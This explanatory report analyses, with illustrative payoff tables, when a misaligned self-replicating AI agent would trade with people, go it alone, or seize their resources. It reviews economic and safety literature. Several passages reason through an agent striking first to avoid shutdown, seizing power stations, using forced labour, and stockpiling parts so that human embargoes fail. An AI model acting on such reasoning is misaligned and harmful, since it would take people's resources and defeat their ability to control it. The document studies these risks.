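# When Cooperation Stops Paying: What Self-Replicating AI Agents Would Gain from Dealing with Humans

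## What it means for cooperation to stop paying

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. It plans, uses software tools and, if someone gives it an account, can buy and sell. A self-replicating agent can also start copies of itself, and a fully self-replicating one can build the computers those copies run on and the robots they act through. Economists, lawyers and philosophers have begun to ask how such an agent would treat people if it were *misaligned*, meaning that it had goals people did not intend. Much of their disagreement is about what the agent would gain by dealing with people and what it could get without them.

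Suppose an agent runs on a few racks of servers and gets its electricity and repairs from people in exchange for programming work. The figures here are illustrative. A month of running is worth 100 units to the agent's own goal. The programming it does for its suppliers uses up 60 of them, so it keeps 40. If the suppliers stopped dealing with it, it would stop running and get 0. The agent then buys solar panels and repair robots so that it can supply itself. At first these use up 75 units a month, which is worse than trading with people. With practice this falls to 60, and later to 50.

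At every stage the agent has three options. *Cooperation* means trading, keeping agreements and leaving the other side's people and property alone. *Going it alone* means neither trading with people nor attacking them. *Seizure* means taking people's resources or control by force or fraud, which includes both faking an electricity account and waging war. Suppose the agent's power and repairs are worth 100 units a month to it. If seizing them would take 30 units of effort and bring an expected 60 units of penalties, such as people cutting its lines or confiscating its servers, the agent would gain 10 units a month from seizure.

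A party's *outside option* is the best it can get without an agreement, whether by acting alone or by taking things by force. Its *gain from cooperation* is what it gets by cooperating minus that outside option.

| Situation (illustrative) | Cooperation | Going it alone | Seizure | Gain from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot supply itself | 40 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Supplies itself at a cost of 75 | 40 | 25 | 10 | 15 |
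| Supplies itself at a cost of 60 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Supplies itself at a cost of 50 | 40 | 50 | 10 | −10 |
| The same, and people cannot penalise it | 40 | 50 | 70 | −30 |

When self-supply costs 75, the agent gains less from dealing with people but still does better to keep buying from them. At 60 it gains nothing from them and could equally well stay or leave. At 50 it does better to leave, and people lose a customer, but attacking them would be worth only 10 to the agent, compared with 50 for leaving. Seizure is the best option only in the last row, where the penalty has been removed. So "the agent gains less", "the agent gains nothing" and "the agent would do better by attacking" are three separate claims, and evidence for one may not establish the next.

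An agent may depend heavily on people's work and still do better by seizing it than by trading for it. In the first row, the agent cannot supply itself at all, yet without the penalty, seizure is worth 70, compared with 40 for trading and 0 for solitude.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Most of the formal work on this question starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two parties does better by cheating, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither cheated. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) gives a version with a buyer, a seller and no court to enforce the sale. If the seller delivers and the buyer pays, each gets 3, the *reward* (R). If neither does, each gets 1, the *punishment* (P). A buyer who takes the goods and keeps the money gets 5, the *temptation* (T), and the seller who delivered for nothing gets 0, the *sucker's payoff*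 (S). Cheating brings 5 instead of 3 against an honest partner and 1 instead of 0 against a cheat, so both cheat and each gets 1.

A party can have two motives for cheating, which *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) calls *greed* and *fear*. Greed is T − R, what a party gains by cheating an honest partner, and fear is P − S, what it saves by not being the only honest one. In the sale, greed is 2 and fear is 1. One motive can be strong when the other is weak. An agent that people had no means of harming would have little to fear from them, but T − R could be as large as ever. An agent with no use for anything people own might still strike first because it expected them to switch it off.

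Salib and Goldstein think both motives would be present by default. Under current law, an AI system is its developer's property. The developer would rather retrain or delete a misaligned system than let it use computing power for its own ends, and the system can better achieve its own goals if it prevents this. They model the standoff with the payoffs of the sale multiplied by a thousand: 5,000 for attacking a side that does not attack, 0 for the side attacked, 3,000 each if neither attacks, and 1,000 each if both do. Only the order of the payoffs matters. That order follows from their assumptions that the winner gets to use what the loser would have consumed, that fighting destroys part of it, and that attacking is better than having to defend. They acknowledge that a different game might fit, and chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

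The peaceful move in that model is "ignore", so the 3,000 is a payoff for the two sides leaving each other alone. Trade enters only when Salib and Goldstein add enforceable contracts to the game. This matters for reading the literature because "cooperation" in a prisoner's dilemma can mean trade or merely leaving the other side alone, and an agent might stop doing the first but continue the second.

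A single round also leaves out future payoffs. The *discount factor* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff in the next round is worth now. If rounds are a month apart and the discount factor is 0.9, a reward of 3 next month is worth 2.7 today, and the same reward a month later is worth 2.43. With a factor of 0.5, they are worth 1.5 and 0.75. A more patient agent, which has a higher discount factor, therefore loses more when it wrecks a profitable relationship. How much more depends on its outside option, which is what it would get without the relationship. If it would get 1 a month, it loses 2 for each month without trade, but if it could make 2.5 a month by itself, it loses only 0.5. These figures are again illustrative.

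### Copying software and building machines

"Self-replicating" covers two abilities: copying software, which is easy, and running the copies, which is much harder. Salib and Goldstein write that replication is no harder for an AI than copying and pasting, and that an unsupervised AI population could soon outnumber people many times over. But they also point out that a copy can't do any work without hardware and electricity. An agent with enough chips for 1,000 copies can run only 1,000, even if it saves its file to a million disks.

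The hard ability for AI to gain is physical self-sufficiency, which means making and maintaining chips, power plants and robots with no input that only people can supply. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, discuss a test that Cotra proposed: if a plague killed every human, could the AI systems keep their power stations going, repair what broke, mine quartz, turn it into chips and go on growing in number? Cotra thinks it more likely than not that AI will reach this point within ten years. Lee puts the chance at under 10% within twenty years. His median is fifty years, with a 10 or 20% chance of never. Because two well-informed people disagree this much, their forecasts are not a good basis for any date.

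The agent with the solar panels falls well short of that test. It bought the panels and the robots, and once they wear out and its spare parts run out, it will have to buy more from people or learn to make them.

### Five premises

With these terms in place, the argument that cooperation would stop paying comes down to five premises.

1. The agent wants more resources and gives human welfare no weight.
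2. Its copies do the work that people do, for less than people cost.
3. Its machines can build more machines without people.
4. People can no longer make a broken agreement costly for it.
5. Seizing what it wants costs it less than buying it or abstaining.

The usual support for the first premise is the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that almost any final goal is easier to reach with more resources, so agents with very different goals will all tend to acquire them. The economist Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, builds in the rest of the premise by defining a misaligned system as one that assigns zero weight to human welfare. Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imagined machine, which takes over all the world's productive resources to make paperclips, with the computer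 scientist Stuart Russell's hope for machines that learn human values and fully internalise them. The first premise describes only the paperclip maker, so the argument does not apply to an agent that cares about people.

The agent may not have to care very much about people for seizure to lose its advantage. In the last row of the table, seizure is worth 70 and going it alone 50. If people lose 100 units in the seizure, and the agent counts each of those units as a fifth of a unit lost to itself, the value of seizure drops to 50 and the advantage is gone. The one-fifth is only illustrative, since the necessary weight would be higher if seizure were easier or people lost less. But giving people's losses no weight at all is a strong assumption, and in close cases a modest departure from it changes the answer.

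If the first three premises hold in full, the agent can do without people. It can make cheap copies of itself instead of hiring them, and use machines that build machines instead of buying from them. However, by the principle of comparative advantage, an agent that beats people at everything may still hire them if its own computing power has better uses. None of this implies that it would attack. Thompson remarks that a self-sufficient system with no interest in what people own would have little reason to steal from them, but might still do them great harm, for instance through pollution.

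But Thompson's remark holds only if the agent is indifferent, and premise 1 rules that out. A self-sufficient agent can manage without people's resources but may still have a use for them. If its goal has no upper limit, it can run every chip it makes and still use a nearby power station. The first three premises therefore give the agent a motive to seize people's resources. Whether it does so depends on what it would lose by trying, which the last two premises address.

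Premise 4 concerns what happens to the agent after it seizes something, such as lawsuits, lost customers, cut cables or a shutdown. Premise 5 concerns the seizure itself, meaning the effort, the weapons, the damage to the thing taken and the trouble of holding on to it. In the table, seizure takes 30 in effort, compared with 60 for buying and 50 for self-supply, so premise 5 holds in every row, but it makes no difference until the penalty of 60 disappears. If people could not punish anything, but the fighting wrecked enough equipment to raise the figure for seizure from 30 to 55, the agent would get 45 by seizing and 50 by supplying itself, so it would supply itself. Seizure is the best option only if both premises are true.

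The later premises are not entirely independent of the earlier ones. A supplier's simplest penalty is to stop supplying, which would not hurt an agent with its own power plant. The table holds the penalty fixed at 60 to keep the two premises separate, but in practice premise 3 would weaken premise 4. It would not eliminate premise 4, since people could still bomb the power plant.

Premise 3 looks necessary for one harm, human extinction. Cotra observes that an AI would seem to need self-sufficiency before it could kill all humans, because until then it would be killing the people who maintain it. It would not need self-sufficiency to steal from people or coerce them.

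### Who expects cooperation to end

Thompson presents the pessimistic view as conventional wisdom, citing Bostrom and the philosophers Leonard Dung and Joe Carlsmith. On this view, a system with alien motives and abilities far beyond ours would have no interest in cooperating and would take what it wanted. Based on his own model, Thompson thinks outright ravaging would require several safeguards to fail at once. But in much of that model, the dominant system skims or taxes people without paying them, which this report counts as seizure. He is mostly optimistic about people surviving, and less so about anyone continuing to trade with them.

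Salib and Goldstein are more hopeful about trade. They argue that it could stay worthwhile long after AI systems outperform people at every task, provided the law lets those systems own property and enforce contracts, and they draw on the economist Noah Smith's case that human labour would keep its value. But they accept that an agent would have no reason to deal with people if it could defeat them with almost no effort or loss and faced no limits on its own labour. They therefore agree with the pessimists that there is a point where cooperation stops being worthwhile, but disagree about how far away it is and whether any real system would reach it.

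In his solo paper *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein is more pessimistic about the period before that point. He sets aside systems vastly stronger than people, because models of strategic conflict would no more apply to them than to a person stepping on an anthill. War between rough equals harms both sides, so some peaceful division should leave both better off. He still thinks cooperation is relatively likely to break down into war while it benefits both sides, because they may misjudge each other's strength, and because a deal is hard to trust when one side expects to be much more powerful soon.

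## Why a more capable agent might still hire people

Premise 2 is that an agent's copies do the work that people do, for less than people cost. This need not be true even once machines are better than people at everything, because an agent that does one job gives up the chance to do another, and the value of that other job is part of the cost of doing the first.

A party has an *absolute advantage* at a task when it can do the task with fewer resources than the other party. Comparative advantage depends on *opportunity cost*, the value of the best alternative a party gives up. Salib and Goldstein explain the difference with Alice, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour, and Betty, an accountant. Alice has the absolute advantage at preparing her own tax return because she could do it in half an hour, while Betty would need an hour. But Alice could earn $500 in fees in that half hour, and Betty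 charges $300 for the job, so Alice saves $200 by hiring her.

People could also sell an agent things they own, if the agent could put them to better use. Salib and Goldstein concede that this trade would last only until the agent had bought those things. Their hopes for a lasting peace therefore depend on human labour still being worth something by then. If it were not, their case for giving AI systems legal rights would fail, and an agent would again do best by seizing whatever people had left.

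They think people may keep some absolute advantages for longer than expected. Training data may be scarce for some jobs, robots may stay clumsier than human hands at delicate work, and systems trained on human writing might even prefer to have people do certain things for its own sake. But they expect AI to eventually overtake people at every task that AI systems value economically. After that, an agent has reason to hire people only if it has a better use for the resources it would need to do the work itself.

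### What an agent runs short of

Alice hires Betty because Alice is short of time. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argued that AI systems would be short of computing power, which human brains and muscles don't use. In Smith's example, a unit of computing power produces $1,000 of value if it runs an AI doctor for an hour's appointment, or $2,000 if it runs an AI electrical engineer. A human doctor produces only $200 in the same hour. If she takes the appointment and the AI does the engineering, the total is $2,200. If the AI takes the appointment, the total is $1,000 plus whatever she produces in another job, so she should take the appointment unless she could produce more than $1,200 in that job.

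Readers objected that computing would become too cheap for this to matter. Smith replied that no amount of computing would be enough, because more AI makes society richer, a richer society spends more on the things AI does best, and this spending raises the opportunity cost of using AI for anything else. The argument requires only that someone still has to choose where to use AI.

Smith had in mind an economy in which people own the AI systems and keep the profits. He lists the possibility of AI owning its own means of production as a separate worry. Salib and Goldstein apply his argument to that case. They imagine a misaligned AI that values finding prime numbers above everything else. It is better than people at every job involved in building and maintaining itself, and much better at mathematics. But while it is using chips to steer a repair robot around the server racks, it can't use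 them to find primes. It may do better to hire a human technician and pay with something it can make at a lower opportunity cost, such as a vaccine formula.

Salib and Goldstein give two conditions for this kind of trade to last:

- The agent remains short of some resource that human workers use little of.
- It always has a valuable use for one more unit of that resource.

An agent short of chips can meet the first condition, because people don't need AI chips to live. But an agent short of energy would compete with its own workers for energy. The prime-number agent also meets the second condition, since there are infinitely many primes and it can always find more with more computing.

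An agent with a modest goal might not hire people. Suppose it wanted only to keep one small website online and had no wish to stockpile spare chips as insurance. Most of its chips would sit idle, so it could use them for repairs at no loss and would have no reason to pay a technician. An unlimited desire for resources gives an agent a motive to seize a power station, but it also makes the agent's chip time valuable enough for it to hire people.

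### The hiring condition

An agent gains by hiring a person for a task if

wage + transaction cost < chip-hours saved × value of a chip-hour

The transaction cost covers finding, instructing, checking and paying the person. The value of a chip-hour is what one more hour on a chip would add to the agent's goal, converted into dollars. Suppose a repair takes a person an hour and would take the agent half a chip-hour with a robot. If a chip-hour is worth $40, hiring saves $20 of chip time. If dealing with the person costs $3, the agent gains from hiring at any wage below $17. If a chip-hour is worth $4, hiring saves only $2 of chip time, which is less than the $3 cost of dealing with the person, so the agent wouldn't hire even someone who worked for free.

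| Value of a chip-hour (illustrative) | Chip time saved | Most the agent would pay |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | $20 | $17 |
| $16 | $8 | $5 |
| $10 | $5 | $2 |
| $4 | $2 | No wage works |

Premise 2 is true of a task when the most the agent would pay is less than the least a person would accept. It can be true of some tasks and false of others, and a more capable agent doesn't automatically make it true. Suppose a software upgrade halves the chip time needed for every task, from repairs to prime-hunting. The repair now takes a quarter of a chip-hour, but the agent can find twice as many primes in a chip-hour. Doing the repair itself would still mean forgoing the same number of primes, so the most it would pay a person is unchanged. If the upgrade helps only with repairs, that amount falls.

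Transaction costs complicate Smith's reply about abundance, because instructing and checking a person also takes chip time. If the agent spends a tenth of a chip-hour on this, at $40 a chip-hour, the most it would pay drops from $17 to $13. If it spends half a chip-hour, hiring saves no chip time. Hiring wouldn't become worthwhile in that case even if chip time were more valuable, because the cost of supervision would rise as fast as the saving. This problem may be especially likely for highly capable agents, which might need less chip time to do a repair than to explain it.

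### What copying changes

Suppose Alice could copy herself for free. If the copies needed no resources, one of them would do the tax return and Betty would lose the job. But suppose each copy needs a desk, the town has a fixed number of desks, and each desk used by Alice or a copy brings in $1,000 an hour. Doing the tax return still uses up $500 of desk time, so Betty still gets the work.

The agent's chips play the same role as Alice's desks. Salib and Goldstein accept that AI systems won't be short of time, since they can copy themselves and work in parallel. But the copies still have to share the chips, so each repair uses half a chip-hour that could have been spent on primes. Copying alone therefore doesn't necessarily end trade, though that could change if chips became very cheap.

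Copying does remove one source of high wages. A surgeon can charge a lot partly because training another one takes many years. Once one copy of an agent learns surgery, every copy can have the skill, so a patient with access to the agent has no reason to pay the surgeon more than the chip time would cost.

### Wages when computing can replace labour

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) works out what would happen to wages across a whole economy. Restrepo, an economist who discloses that he sits on an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, makes two main assumptions. The first is that AI eventually becomes able to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing, and that the amount each kind needs settles at some level above zero. The second is that the supply of computing is finite at any moment but grows without limit. Markets in the model are competitive, so workers and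 chips each earn what one more worker or chip would add to output.

He divides work into *bottleneck* work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, and *supplementary* work, which doesn't. Producing energy and maintaining infrastructure are among his examples of bottlenecks, and the arts and hospitality may be supplementary. He proves that all bottleneck work is eventually automated, meaning that AI does at least some of it. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

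Y = A(Q + H)

Here Q is the total supply of computing, A is the output from one more unit of it, and H is the computing needed to replace all human workers. People and chips now add to output separately, and a worker is worth as much as the computing they save, which would be the full $20 in the repair example. This is the hiring condition when there is no transaction cost and employers compete enough to push the wage up to the limit. An agent that was the only employer could offer less.

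Restrepo explains that AI has to help with every essential task, because if people alone did one, their fixed numbers would hold back everything else. He adds that this is consistent with comparative advantage, which never required full specialisation. In the textbook version, a large enough country makes both goods itself and sets their relative price. People can still work alongside AI, but the cost of computing limits what they can earn. Supplementary work that AI leaves to people pays even less than the cost of the computing needed to replace it, since otherwise someone would automate it.

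Labour's share of income falls towards zero in this economy. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for a human brain, about 10²¹ for all the world's computers today, and perhaps 10⁵⁴ for those of the distant future. At the higher estimate, ten billion brains would perform 10²⁸ operations a second, far more than all of today's computers but a negligible fraction of the future total.

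But wages do not fall to zero, and Restrepo shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. Suppose some workers left to form a zone without AI and produced there what they earned before AI. Competitive markets already arrange production as efficiently as possible, so their leaving can't increase total output, and they must have been contributing at least that much before they left. Some individual workers could still lose. The result also assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources, and Restrepo accepts that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for any other resource. It also assumes that people in the zone keep their tools.

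The model supports only part of Smith's reply about abundance. If a shortage of chips holds back automation, the value of computing falls during the transition and settles above zero. That is enough to keep wages positive, but Smith expects the value to rise endlessly. Restrepo also considers an economy in which AI does scientific research. There, new technology keeps making both chips and workers more productive, so by his equations the value of each would keep rising, though more slowly than total output.

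Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find a worse result for workers during the transition. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time, while only people can do those above it. The tasks are complements, so extra work on one does little to make up for too little work on another. People earn more than machines as long as they are scarce compared with the tasks only they can do. Once machines can do enough tasks, some people have to do the same tasks as machines, and the wage falls to what a machine would earn for the same amount of work.

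This happens when the share of tasks that machines can do reaches K / (K + L), where K is the supply of machines and L the supply of labour. That share is one half when the two supplies are equal, and about 91% when there is ten times as much machinery as labour. Korinek and Suh calculate that, when tasks are strongly complementary, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then drop by about 85%. Workers would have little warning, because their pay would rise fastest shortly before it fell.

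Whether wages recover depends on which tasks remain for people and how quickly people build machines. If there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, wages may rise forever. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse, however much people save and invest. The second case applies to an agent that is better than people at everything. Korinek and Suh also show that a society could support wages by reserving jobs such as priest or judge for people. A misaligned agent would have no reason to do that, unless it had the preference for human work that Salib and Goldstein speculate about.

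Smith takes some comfort from the Korinek–Suh model because wages in it fall only partway and people never become obsolete. He also says the fall comes abruptly, when machines take over the last task, but it can come while many tasks still need people if investment in machines lags behind automation. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarises the same scenarios and makes the connection with chips explicit by stating that labour and computing earn equal returns after the collapse.

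Neither model contains a misaligned agent, but their equations apply whether or not people want the output. For the prime-number agent, output would be primes, and the models would give the value of a technician's work in primes. Feeding people, which Restrepo lists as a possible bottleneck, would matter to that agent only because its workers need to eat.

### Ants, and the cost of dealing with people

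Pessimists often sum up their case by saying that people don't trade with ants. One reply is that a superior being has opportunity costs, so it might have a use for ants. In the podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin suggest that Restrepo's model can be read as a formal version of this reply. But the model leaves out transaction costs, which are the whole reason people don't trade with ants.

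Grace (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, argues in *We Don't Trade with Ants* that ants could do plenty of work worth paying for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or the outsides of tall buildings. She estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about 2 kg of food a day, which would cost about $3 in sugar, and allows $5 to make the job attractive. Based on how fast meat ants strip a carcass, she calculates that such a colony could move about 70 grams a day, which she guesses is more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner costs about $35 an hour, so a deal seems possible even for a job where ants have few advantages.

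People don't trade with ants because they can't tell ants what they want or that they would pay for it. Grace adds that an ant may lack the memory and stable identity needed to keep a promise made five minutes earlier. Even a very simple deal, in which the ants leave the house and get a plate of honey in the garden, would benefit both sides if anyone could propose it. She thinks this obstacle won't apply to AI systems, because they can talk to people. In terms of the hiring condition, the transaction cost is low enough for trade with people, though it is too high for trade with ants.

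The condition also depends on how much chip time people would save. Grace concedes that although ants can do many things people can't, people may eventually be able to do nothing that AI can't. They would then be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to us. She expects people to keep some niche uses for a while. For those to last, hiring a person would also have to be cheaper than building a machine for the job. If ants could talk, but a $4 robot cleaned the cafeteria just as well, the ants would have to accept less than $5 or lose the work.

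Hiring people also exposes the agent to sabotage. Unlike ants, people can understand and remember a contract, but they can also plan to break it. A technician who can mend a server rack can also pull out its cables, and may want to if the employer is a misaligned AI. The agent then has to pay for guards or cameras, or keep people away from its most valuable machines and lose some of the saving from hiring them.

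Communication doesn't always lead to trade, either. People can tell a dog what they want and reward it for obeying, and they trained horses to do complicated work for thousands of years. They owned these animals, bred them to be more useful, and decided how much to feed them, without bargaining over wages. Grace gives good reasons to think that an agent *could* make a deal with people, but an agent with enough power might not need one.

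### Starvation wages and forced labour

The most an agent is willing to pay a person may be too little to live on. In the repair example, suppose a person needs $5 an hour to cover food and shelter. The agent would pay that much only if a chip-hour were worth at least $16. If a chip-hour were worth $10, the agent would pay at most $2. People might still have a comparative advantage at repairs, but they couldn't survive on the wage. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* makes the same point about workers in general. We can infer from comparative advantage that some human labour will stay valuable, but not how many jobs there will be, what they will pay or who will get the gains.

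Smith accepts that good wages are possible but not guaranteed, and he raises the example of horses himself. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but motor vehicles still replaced them because the land and human effort needed to keep them had become more valuable elsewhere. He expects governments to step in before the same happens to people. That is reasonable if people still control the AI systems, but intervention would help less against an agent that governments can't control.

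*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, objects that the principle rests on simplifying assumptions that fail far from the setting it was made for. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* identifies an assumption that matters a great deal here, that both parties can choose to be left alone, which horses never could. In the economist David Ricardo's original example, England needs 220 hours of work to make one unit each of cloth and wine without trade, and Portugal needs 170. Either country can go back to making both goods itself if the other offers bad terms.

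*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* also discusses a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, that Ricardo's principle didn't imply Europeans would gain more wealth by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land. The post replies that trade could have made Europeans richer, but agrees that conquest might have made them richer still. A conqueror could even keep Ricardo's division of labour by putting everyone to work where they had a comparative advantage, without paying them.

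An agent could treat its technicians in the same way. Suppose it pays $12 for the repair, plus the $3 it costs to deal with a person, for a total of $15, and saves $20 of chip time. If it could force someone to do the work for $5 of food and $4 of guarding, plus the same $3, it would spend only $12. The person has a comparative advantage at the repair whether they are paid or forced. If guarding cost $8, forced labour would cost $16, and the agent would do better to pay the wage.

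## What changes when machines can build machines

An agent spends money whether it pays a technician or guards one. It could avoid both costs if its own machines did the repairs, but those machines would also wear out and need replacing. Premise 3 is that the agent's machines can build the replacements without people. If they can, people can no longer stop the agent by refusing to sell to it. People also lose income, because an agent that can make more chips has less reason to pay them for work that saves chip time.

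### What a copy needs in order to run

Before a copy of an agent can run, and for as long as it runs, people currently have to:

- make the chips, along with the memory, cables and cooling equipment around them
- generate electricity and carry it to the site
- mine and refine the raw materials
- build the data centres, factories and roads
- repair whatever breaks
- provide legal access, such as bank accounts, permits, leases and identity checks

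Legal access is the only item on the list that depends on what people allow rather than on what machines can do. An agent with excellent robots might still be unable to rent a server in its own name, though it wouldn't need a lease if it controlled an island and everything on it.

Chips are probably the hardest item to replace. A furnace first heats quartz with carbon to make crude silicon, and a chemical plant turns the silicon into a gas, purifies it and deposits it as a solid. Another plant melts this very pure silicon, pulls it into a single crystal and saws the crystal into thin wafers. A chip factory coats each wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, prints a pattern on it, etches the pattern, adds another layer of material and repeats the cycle many times. Other machines test the chips, cut them apart, package them and mount them on boards.

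Each step uses equipment from other factories. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only seller of the machines that print the finest patterns, and it buys mirrors and lasers from specialist suppliers. Those suppliers need measuring instruments, which contain chips. Parts of the supply chain therefore lead back to the chip factory instead of ending at a quartz mine, and an agent would need the whole loop to keep any part of it going for long. If it seized only the chip factory, it could make chips until it ran out of the light-sensitive chemical or a pump failed that it couldn't rebuild on site.

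### Closure

Engineers use the word *closure* for a factory's ability to make everything it is made of. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), a chapter of the NASA study *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, considered whether a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon could build more factories like itself. The NASA team split closure into three requirements: *matter closure*, the ability to handle and shape materials in every way the system's own construction requires; *energy closure*, the ability to generate enough power in the right form; and *information closure*, the ability to control the whole process. The team imagined that computers or human operators on Earth would supervise a factory with only partial information closure. A very capable AI agent might supply that supervision itself, but it would still need matter and energy closure.

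"Self-replicating" can describe very different achievements, depending on what a machine starts with. The team imagined a row of finished robots that each lacked only a fuse. The first robot puts a fuse into its neighbour, which becomes a working duplicate of the first. In a sense the robot has reproduced, but whoever built the row did nearly all the work. At the other extreme, the team imagined a machine that could build a copy of itself from a hot gas of random atoms. A program that copies itself onto a finished computer is close to the robot with the fuse.

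For a factory to reach closure, its list of parts must be finite. Making a part may require a new tool, which has parts of its own, and those may require more tools. The list stays finite if each part adds less than one new part on average, and grows forever if each adds more than one. For illustration, suppose a factory starts with 1,000 kinds of parts and each kind adds half a new kind on average. The tools add 500 kinds, the tools for making those add 250, and the total approaches 2,000. If each kind added 0.9 new kinds, the total would approach 10,000.

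The team saw no fundamental obstacle to complete closure, since the industrial economy as a whole already makes all its own machines. But that economy includes people, and the team did not know how small a self-sufficient economy of machines could be. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a later paper on lunar manufacturing, treats near-complete closure as the most critical issue for self-replication, because the factory has to make all its tools as well as its parts.

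Earlier studies of space manufacturing, cited by the NASA team, estimated that 90–96% closure was attainable for certain kinds of production, but those factories did not have to replicate themselves. The team called the remaining 4–10% "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. These items are light but hard to make, so measuring closure by mass can be misleading. An agent that can make everything in a 60 kg robot except 100 g of chips can make 99.8% of the robot by mass, but it still can't build a complete one.

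The team also calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to get the elements it needed. A factory with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry would need 2,984 kg of soil for each kilogram of factory. A design with only 18 elements would need 45 kg. In both cases, 2 to 14 kg of soil would supply more than 90% of the materials, so most of the digging would be for the last few per cent. The team concluded that it might be cheaper to import those remaining materials from Earth.

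The Moon lacks the rich ores that miners use on Earth, so the exact figures don't transfer. But an agent on Earth would have the same reason to keep trading even if it *could* become fully self-sufficient, because buying the last 5% from people may be much cheaper than making it. An agent that expected people to cut it off might become self-sufficient anyway, as insurance, or redesign its machines to need fewer rare materials, as in the 18-element factory. Its machines might then be worse than the ones people could help it build, but it would be able to replace them.

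### Why a small remaining need matters

Suppose each new machine needs 0.05 units of a part that only people can make, and people supply 1,000 units a year. The agent can then build at most 1,000 / 0.05 = 20,000 machines a year, no matter how many robots, mines and power stations it has. With S for the yearly supply and d for the amount in each machine, the ceiling is

machines per year = S / d

| Units of the part in each machine (illustrative) | Most machines the agent can build in a year |
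|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20,000 |
| 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 |
| 0 | No limit from this part |

An agent that starts with 1,000 machines and doubles them every year has 32,000 after five years. Doubling again would take 1,600 units of the part, which is more than people supply in a year. From then on, the agent can add only 20,000 machines a year, so each doubling takes longer than the one before. This limit rises as d falls, but disappears only when d reaches zero.

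The makers of the part could be in a strong position. One unit is enough for 20 machines, so if each machine is worth $100,000 more to the agent than its other inputs cost, a unit is worth up to $2 million. The makers' share would depend on bargaining. There may also be very few makers, so the agent could depend completely on human work without needing most people.

Refusing to sell the part would stop the agent from building new machines, but the old ones would keep running until they wore out. Suppose it has 20,000 machines that each last ten years. It needs to replace 2,000 a year to keep the same number, which takes 100 units of the part. A stockpile of 500 units would last five years. The embargo fails if the agent learns to make the part in four years, but if learning takes eight, its fleet starts to shrink after the fifth.

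Substitutes would make the stockpile last longer. If the agent redesigned its machines to use 0.02 units each, it would need only 40 units a year, and the same stockpile would last twelve and a half years. It could also salvage parts from broken machines. Threatening to withhold parts is therefore most effective before the agent has built up a large reserve, which may be well before people have any reason to distrust it. A company selling parts to a growing customer also has no obvious reason to ask how many the customer is storing.

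### A ceiling on the price of chip time

Even if people still make something the agent needs, it would pay them less for everything else as hardware gets cheaper. In the repair example, a chip-hour was worth $40 and dealing with a person cost $3, so the agent would pay the person up to $17 to save half a chip-hour.

Suppose the agent can now build a chip and power it for 40,000 hours, about four and a half years of continuous running, for $400,000, or $10 a chip-hour. It has no reason to spend $17 to free half a chip-hour that it could replace for $5. After the $3 of transaction costs, it would pay the technician at most $2. If the cost of building and powering the chip fell to $160,000, or $4 an hour, half a chip-hour would be worth only $2, less than the transaction costs, and the agent would not hire the technician at any wage.

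| Cost of building and powering a chip (illustrative) | Cost of a chip-hour | Most the agent would pay for the repair |
|---|---|---|
| $1,600,000 | $40 | $17 |
| $400,000 | $10 | $2 |
| $160,000 | $4 | No wage works |

This is a problem for Smith's argument that growing demand will keep computing valuable. If the agent can keep building chips that provide computing at $10 an hour, higher demand leads it to build more chips, but doesn't raise what it would pay to save an hour of chip time. The agent will always have more prime numbers to find, and so a use for more chips, but it still wouldn't pay a technician more than it would cost to replace the chip time the technician saves. Smith's conclusion holds only if computing power is also hard to expand.

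Chip factories take time to build, and until new ones open, chip time can be worth much more than it costs to make. If demand grows faster than factory capacity, the shortage could last a long time. The cost of a chip-hour may also rise as the agent uses up the best sites and the cheapest energy. A higher cost would support wages, but the agent would then be competing with its own workers for land and energy.

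People who make an irreplaceable part might unintentionally help other workers. If every chip needs their part and they charge a lot for it, chip time stays expensive, so the agent has a reason to hire technicians who save chip time. Once the agent learns to make the part, the suppliers lose their sales and the technicians' wages fall with the price of a chip-hour. As in Korinek and Suh's model, workers' pay might be very high shortly before it drops.

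A lower wage would not necessarily make people poorer, because machines that build machines could also make food and houses cheaply. If a technician's cost of living fell from $5 an hour to $1, a wage of $2 would still cover it. Much would depend on land and energy, which don't become more plentiful just because robots do. If the agent wanted to cover farmland with solar panels, food could become more expensive while everything else became cheaper.

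### The industrial explosion

How long any of this would take depends on how quickly machines could multiply. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, consider what would happen if robot factories could build more and better robot factories. They work at Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, and they describe their work as a rough research note. They expect three stages:

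1. AI directs human workers, telling them what to do as they do it and reorganising the firms they work for. Physical output might rise about tenfold.
2. Robots replace the workers, and whole networks of factories become able to reproduce themselves.
3. Very small machines build things at the scale of atoms, which could be much faster because small objects take less time to make.

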